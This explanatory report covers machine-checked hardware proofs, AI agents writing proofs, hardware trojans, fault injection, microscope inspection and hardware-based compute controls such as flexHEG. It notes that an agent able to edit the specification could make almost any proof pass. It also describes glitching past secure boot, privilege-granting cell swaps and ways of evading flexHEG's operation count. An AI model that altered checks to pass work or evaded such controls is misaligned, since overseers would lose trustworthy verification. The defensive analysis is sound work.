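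The other obstacle is size. A circuit with 100 one-bit stores has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. Lau argues that much of this size is needless. A queue of eight places that holds one item can be in eight different states, depending on where the item sits, but the item's position affects nothing outside the queue. A proof assistant can treat the queue as a list with one item, whereas a tool that works on raw circuit states has to consider all eight, and the numbers multiply across every queue and counter in the design.

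One way around this is to keep the secure part of the chip small. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, Tan, Biernacki and colleagues (2023) verified a unit that sits inside a processor and is the only place where secret data is ever unencrypted. To add two numbers, the unit decrypts them, adds them and encrypts the sum. It has no instructions for branching on a secret or using one as an address, so programs choose between values with an encrypted conditional move. JasperGold, a commercial tool, proved the correct versions of the circuit free of digital leaks and found the faults in four flawed ones. The data stays secret even if the software has bugs, because the software only handles encrypted values.

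Tan and colleagues limit their claims to small units like this one. They say that complete modern systems easily exceed what current proof tools can handle, and cite earlier work that judged a proof of Intel's SGX infeasible because the proof would have to model every processor feature that software can reach. Makers of most commercial processors prove selected parts correct, simulate the rest, and publish errata for the bugs that both methods missed.

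### Proofs written by AI agents

MTIsolation needed more than five lines of proof for each line of design. The proof assistant checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, which makes writing it a natural job for an AI system.

Early results were poor. In 2024 Kang and colleagues gave language models 79 English descriptions of how a circuit should behave and asked for the matching assertions. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the expert's version exactly in 45.6% of cases. One task was to state that data written to a queue eventually comes out. GPT-4o's answer looked right, but it used a form of "eventually" that no circuit can violate, not even one that loses the data, because the data could still come out later.

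Those models are long out of date, and agents now do much larger jobs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq to prove one stage of a compiler correct for programs that terminate. The researchers gave it a template, offered guidance in English and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the proof. A compiler is software, but its proof has a similar purpose to a processor's, which is to show that two descriptions of a computation agree.

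*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) is the most relevant hardware result. An out-of-order processor runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, as fast commercial processors do. Lau names functional correctness as the main difficulty in extending Granite to such designs. In this work, Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof scripts and helped write the circuit. The agents noticed that one component's specification was wrong, produced examples of behaviour it should have forbidden, and proposed the right correction.

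Another episode from the project shows why people still have to read the specification. The team was adding atomic instructions, which read a memory location and update it in one indivisible step. In the circuit, an atomic update to one address can become visible to other cores while an earlier write to a different address is still waiting in a buffer. The agent's first ISA model ruled this out because it always put the earlier write first. The agent then loosened the model to allow the other order.

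Loosening the specification was right in this case, because RISC-V permits that order unless the program specifies a stricter one. But an agent that can change the specification can make almost any proof succeed, and the proof assistant won't flag the change. The researchers required their own approval for changes to the agreed design and specification. A person can realistically check a specification of 280 lines, or the roughly 700 lines of Granite's contract.

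*CircuitProver* (2026) applies agents to circuit proofs in another proof assistant, Lean 4, and gives them a library of reusable proofs. The compiler and multiprocessor projects are each a single success by an expert team. They show that agents can do most of the writing, but not how often agents get stuck or how much expert time they save.

None of these proofs covers a commercial high-performance processor or an AI accelerator. The out-of-order multiprocessor is closest in structure to a commercial design, but its framework, Fjfj, leaves out clock cycles, as Kami does, so the theorem can't rule out the timing leaks that out-of-order processors are notorious for. Lau lists accelerators as future work and expects that specifying their parts will be the difficulty. A tensor core's specification would include its rules for dropping digits. Xie and colleagues had to infer these rules from outside,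 but NVIDIA's engineers could write them down from the circuit.

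## From a verified circuit to a trusted chip

Lau's proof ends at a circuit description, which a factory still has to turn into silicon. Design tools check the early steps of this process exactly, but once the design reaches the factory, the evidence that the chip matches it comes from measurements and microscopes. Several proposals for controlling AI through its hardware depend on this evidence, because they ask people to trust chips that someone else made.

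### From circuit description to silicon

| Step | Result | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections | An equivalence checker proves that the gates compute what the RTL describes |
| Placement and routing | A layout, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire | A tool extracts the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist. Others check that the factory can make the shapes and that signals arrive in time |
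| Manufacture | Chips | Electrical tests on each chip, and sometimes microscope images of a few |

The logical checks in the first two rows compare one description with another, so a program can complete them. A piece of silicon is a physical object, so somebody has to measure it before it can be compared with a description.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, took the Ibex processor core through the first two steps. Their layouts passed the standard checks, and the circuit worked at 50 MHz in a timing simulation of the worst permitted conditions (high temperature and low voltage). They then changed a few gates in the finished layout files. An attacker who did this after the design was sent to the factory would escape all the earlier checks, because the designers would have run them on the unaltered files.

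### Voltage, temperature and time

A circuit proof gives every wire the value 0 or 1 at each clock tick. A real wire's voltage takes time to change, and it changes more slowly when the supply voltage is low. The proof assumes that every signal settles before the next tick.

At 50 MHz, the clock ticks every 20 nanoseconds. Suppose a signal takes 18 nanoseconds to travel the slowest route through the circuit at the lowest permitted voltage. If an attacker briefly lowers the voltage further, so that the signal takes 22 nanoseconds, the circuit stores a value before the signal has settled. The circuit description assumes this can't happen, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

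Attackers do this on purpose, a technique called fault injection. Many devices have secure boot, which blocks firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. A voltage glitch during the signature check can make an unprotected device accept firmware with no valid signature. Lasers can cause similar faults.

A common defence against glitches is to repeat the check. If a glitch works once in a thousand tries and the attacker tries once a second, a single check lasts about 17 minutes on average. If the attacker must defeat two checks in the same attempt, and the glitches succeed independently, the average rises to about 12 days. A verifier can prove that the program performs both checks, but only experiments on the chip can show how often a glitch works and whether one glitch can defeat both.

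### Changes made at the factory

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send the layout to a manufacturer, and someone can alter it on the way or inside the factory to add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit.

Some trojans hardly change the chip's appearance. Manufacturers add impurities to silicon, a process called doping, to control how each transistor conducts. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that altered doping could change what a gate does without changing its wiring or visible shape. In 2016 another group presented A2, a backdoor built around a hidden capacitor. Running a rare instruction repeatedly charges the capacitor, and the backdoor opens once the charge is high enough. Ordinary tests are unlikely to run the instruction often enough to reveal the backdoor, and a digital model cannot represent a partly charged capacitor.

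These demonstrations show that a chip can differ from a correct design in ways that routine tests miss, but not how often anyone makes such changes to chips on sale.

### Forty changes in 1.5 million cells

In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether they could find such changes with a microscope. Their chips came from four manufacturing generations, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one member of the team altered the design files. The others looked for places where the chips differed from the files, without knowing where the changes were or what kind to expect.

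They took several thousand electron-microscope images of the chips' lowest layers. These layers consist of standard cells, ready-made gates from a library supplied for the manufacturing process, and software compared each cell with the design. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the results were:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Cells examined | More than 1.5 million |
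| Changes found | 37 of 40 |
| Changes missed | 3, all on the 28-nanometre chip |
| False alarms | 500 |

Only about one cell in 3,000 caused a false alarm, but people would still have to examine over 500 cells to confirm 37 real changes. That is manageable for a chip of this size. The misses are more worrying, because a single altered cell may be enough for an attack. The researchers partly blamed image quality, since a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. They hoped that a clean room and better software would help.

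### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They concentrated on vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each kind of cell to remove noise. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the fraction of vias that match, so if 12 of 16 match, the score is 0.75.

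| Chip generation | Average similarity | Pairs with identical vias |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the closest matches are between a gate and its opposite. For example, on the 28-nanometre chip, some buffers, which pass their input on unchanged, have the same pattern of vias as some inverters, which flip it. A sharper picture of the vias would not help tell these gates apart.

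The new method found every change in Puschner and colleagues' original test. But that test mostly swapped cells that were easier to tell apart, and an attacker would choose cells that look alike, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

The altered Ibex layouts show what such an attacker could do. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three cells in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre version. The circuit that checks whether a program has enough privilege then always reported that it did, so any program could read protected memory. The new cells fitted the existing wiring exactly. Ibex is also one of the cores in Athalye's verified security modules, and his proofs cover its circuit description, which these swaps would not change.

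The researchers didn't manufacture the altered chips. This trojan is also fairly crude, since a test that attempted a forbidden access would expose it. A version activated only by a rare trigger would need more swapped cells.

Designers can defend against this by telling their tools not to use any cell that has a look-alike. An attacker can still insert one of these cells, but it will have to replace a cell whose pattern is different. In the 28-nanometre design, banning nine kinds of cell increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%.

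The defence covers only attackers who swap one library cell for another. Some microscopes can detect doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. They also predict that cells will look even more alike in newer generations. Current AI accelerators are several generations past 28 nanometres, so detection rates for them may be lower than the published ones.

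### Inspecting the chip you keep

Preparing a chip for the electron microscope destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain a trojan and the inspectors always recognise it, then the chance of finding at least one in n randomly chosen chips is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one chip in a hundred is bad, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one bad chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If every chip comes from the same altered design, a sample of one is enough. But sampling offers almost no protection to a customer who receives the only altered chip in a large batch.

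Designers could add circuits that look for trojans while the chip is in use. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that the factory could alter those circuits too.

Because silicon is transparent at some infrared wavelengths, a chip can be inspected with infrared light and still be used afterward. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a method in which the chip stays on its circuit board while light shines through its back, reflects off the metal nearest the transistors and enters a camera. The camera can be an ordinary digital one with its infrared filter removed, and the LEDs and simple power supply used in the demonstration were inexpensive.

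The light's wavelength of 1,070 nanometres is far too long to show the vias in a 28-nanometre cell, but the light can show large structures such as blocks of memory. The blog bunniestudios explains why this is useful for the Baochip-1x, a chip with a published circuit description. The owner could erase all the memory listed in the description to remove any malicious code, but an undocumented extra block could keep a copy of the code, and searching every possible address for such a block is impractical. Even a basic home setup would show the extra block, so the owner can count the blocks and compare the total with the design.

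This gives the owner good evidence only that the chip has no extra memory blocks. A two-cell trojan like the one in Ibex would be invisible.

### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want hardware that refuses to run a program unless it comes with a proof. They define the main parts as follows:

- Proof-carrying code is a program that includes a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification.
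- A provable contract uses secure hardware to check that an action complies with a specification before the action happens.
- Provably compliant hardware is physical hardware governed by such a contract.
- A provable meta-contract limits how people may create or change other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

A graphics processor of this kind would receive a program and its proof, check the proof against its contract, and run the program only if the check succeeded. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, since people would need to trust only the specification and the checker. One existing proof checker is 300 lines of Python.

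The software half of this builds on established work. For the hardware half, Tegmark and Omohundro define what the device should do and leave most of the questions about building it as challenges for other researchers:

- A mathematical framework for compliant hardware, including limits on the error from treating a physical device as a computation.
- Formal models of tamper detection. A device might measure temperature, radiation, pressure and electric fields, and erase its keys when something looks wrong. They would like "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack".
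- Sensors whose readings others can trust, perhaps because several independent sensors agree.
- "Design for transparency", meaning hardware built so that the available sensors are guaranteed to detect changes above a certain size. Their example of the danger is A2.

These challenges include most of what separates a verified circuit from a trusted chip. Yet the paper also says the hardware would make it "provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract", a goal that none of the proposed mechanisms yet achieves. The paper mentions Intel's SGX as an existing example of secure hardware, although the Foreshadow attack had extracted SGX's keys five years earlier.

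They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI might find out how. The argument holds only for a complete model of the machine, and a model of zeros and ones leaves out A2's capacitor. People have long disputed whether anyone can model the physics well enough for a proof to apply to a physical machine.

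Design for transparency looks the most achievable of the four challenges because a modest version already exists. Banning look-alike cells makes one kind of change visible under one kind of microscope. This falls far short of detecting every attack, but inspectors can state what it covers and test that claim.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

A more detailed proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG), would add a small device to an AI accelerator instead of redesigning the accelerator around proofs. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out the engineering options in *Part II* of a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA. FlexHEG is meant to let AI developers show that they are keeping to a rule, such as a limit on training computation, without revealing how their models work.

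FlexHEG consists mainly of a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks that the rule is followed, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and accelerator from tampering. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, which they call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through the device to reach the accelerator. The interlock can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, so that only approved machines can read it.

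The computing power an interlock needs depends on where it is placed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other accelerators would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's, while encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. They suggest starting with the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider network, because data centres can replace it without replacing the accelerator.

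Counting the operations behind an AI model shows how the device might work. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each machine kept a single total, B would report 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the count would be 5,000. So each interlock keeps a separate entry for every machine. When data arrives with a log attached, the interlock updates each entry i:

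own log(i) = max(own log(i), received log(i))

A's log now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million machines would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could try to evade the operation count by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back as "external data", so that the count restarts from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect large imports of data, or that the device accept them only after a delay. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months.

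### What a proof could cover

Petrie and Aarne say little about formal verification, but the design divides fairly naturally into parts that suit it and parts that don't.

| Part | What someone could prove | What needs physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | The circuit follows its ISA and leaks no keys through digital timing | The chip matches the circuit and resists glitches |
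| Rule updates | The device accepts an update only with enough valid signatures | The signing keys are still secret |
| Operation counter | Combining logs never counts the same work twice | Each accelerator's own count is accurate |
| Secure enclosure | The control program responds correctly to an alarm | The sensors notice every break-in, and the response is fast enough |

The update rule is a good candidate for proof because it is short, with published pseudocode that takes less than a page. It requires the device to accept an update only if at least k different parties, out of the n authorised to approve updates, have signed it. A proof would have to assume that nobody can forge a signature, and a glitch could still make the chip skip the check.

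The processor could be verified with methods like Lau's and Athalye's, although it would have to be much more powerful than the cores they verified. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main processing blocks in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it can recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Rounding differences between the two chips could hide cheating, as they could when an auditor reruns a prompt. A simulator like Xie and colleagues' would help.

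One proposal for guarding against trojans in the guarantee processor itself is to publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another is to buy three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority output. A third is to use a configurable chip (FPGA), since its regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot.

The enclosure depends almost entirely on physical engineering. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one reacts, for example by destroying the chip with a surge of voltage when it senses a break in a fine mesh of wires. Either kind must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and the openings for air or coolant give an attacker a way in.

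Small enclosures of this kind already protect cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard and knew of no public break of any of them. They still think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### Options and timelines

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. They compare four ways to add it:

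| Option | Estimated time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years until they replace older ones in leading AI work | Needs the manufacturer's help and can't protect existing chips |
| Add it to existing accelerators | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Update the accelerator's firmware | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Hard for outsiders to audit on a proprietary chip |
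| Use software on the host computer | Fastest | Can record approved work but can't stop other work |

The estimate for new accelerators starts when a manufacturer begins work. If one had begun when the report came out in April 2025, the accelerators would arrive between about the end of 2028 and early 2033, well after the target. The middle two options could meet the target only at the optimistic end of their estimates. The fastest options also give the weakest protection, so a government that wanted something by 2027 would have to accept less than the full design.

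The proposed research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, and that a system to describe and check the accelerator's work would take about 20. They don't mention machine-checked proofs in either estimate. Such proofs might add considerably to the work, though AI agents could reduce it.

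### Nothing may bypass the device

FlexHEG relies on the same idea as the small verified program that checks an accelerator's proposals for a chemical plant. The argument needs two statements:

- Proved about the device: it passes on only what the rule allows.
- Assumed about everything else: nothing reaches the accelerator except through the device.

GhostWrite defeated an isolation argument of this form because one instruction didn't use the page tables. On the ThunderX-1, software could change the settings of the controller that was supposed to restrict it. For flexHEG, a bypass could be a cable joining two supposedly separate clusters, a second connection to the accelerator's memory, or a shipment of accelerators diverted before the device was fitted. Better proofs about the guarantee processor wouldn't prevent any of these bypasses.

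Putting the device on the only data path makes the assumption easier to check, because an engineer can trace the connections on a board and look for another way in. A device that sits to one side and reads the accelerator's memory on request is less reliable, because an attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

Even with no bypass, the device directly controls only what crosses the boundary. It needs no model of the accelerator to refuse to send data to an unapproved machine. But to count operations, or to tell whether a program is training an AI model or only running one, it must infer what happens inside the accelerator. Performance counters could supply the operation count if the accelerator reports them correctly, but relying on them puts the large, unverified chip back in the trusted computing base.

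How much a bypass matters depends on the rule being enforced. A secret key or a stolen copy of a model can leak through one compromised device. A very large training run needs thousands of accelerators, so a rule against it can still be enforced if a few enclosures are broken, as long as nobody can break thousands unnoticed. Inspectors can check for tampering on that scale by sampling. If a developer has opened one enclosure in every hundred and tampering always leaves a visible mark, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was opened. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask only for tamper evidence when the aim is to verify past use. If a government might openly abandon an agreement, inspection comes too late, and the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can reach it.
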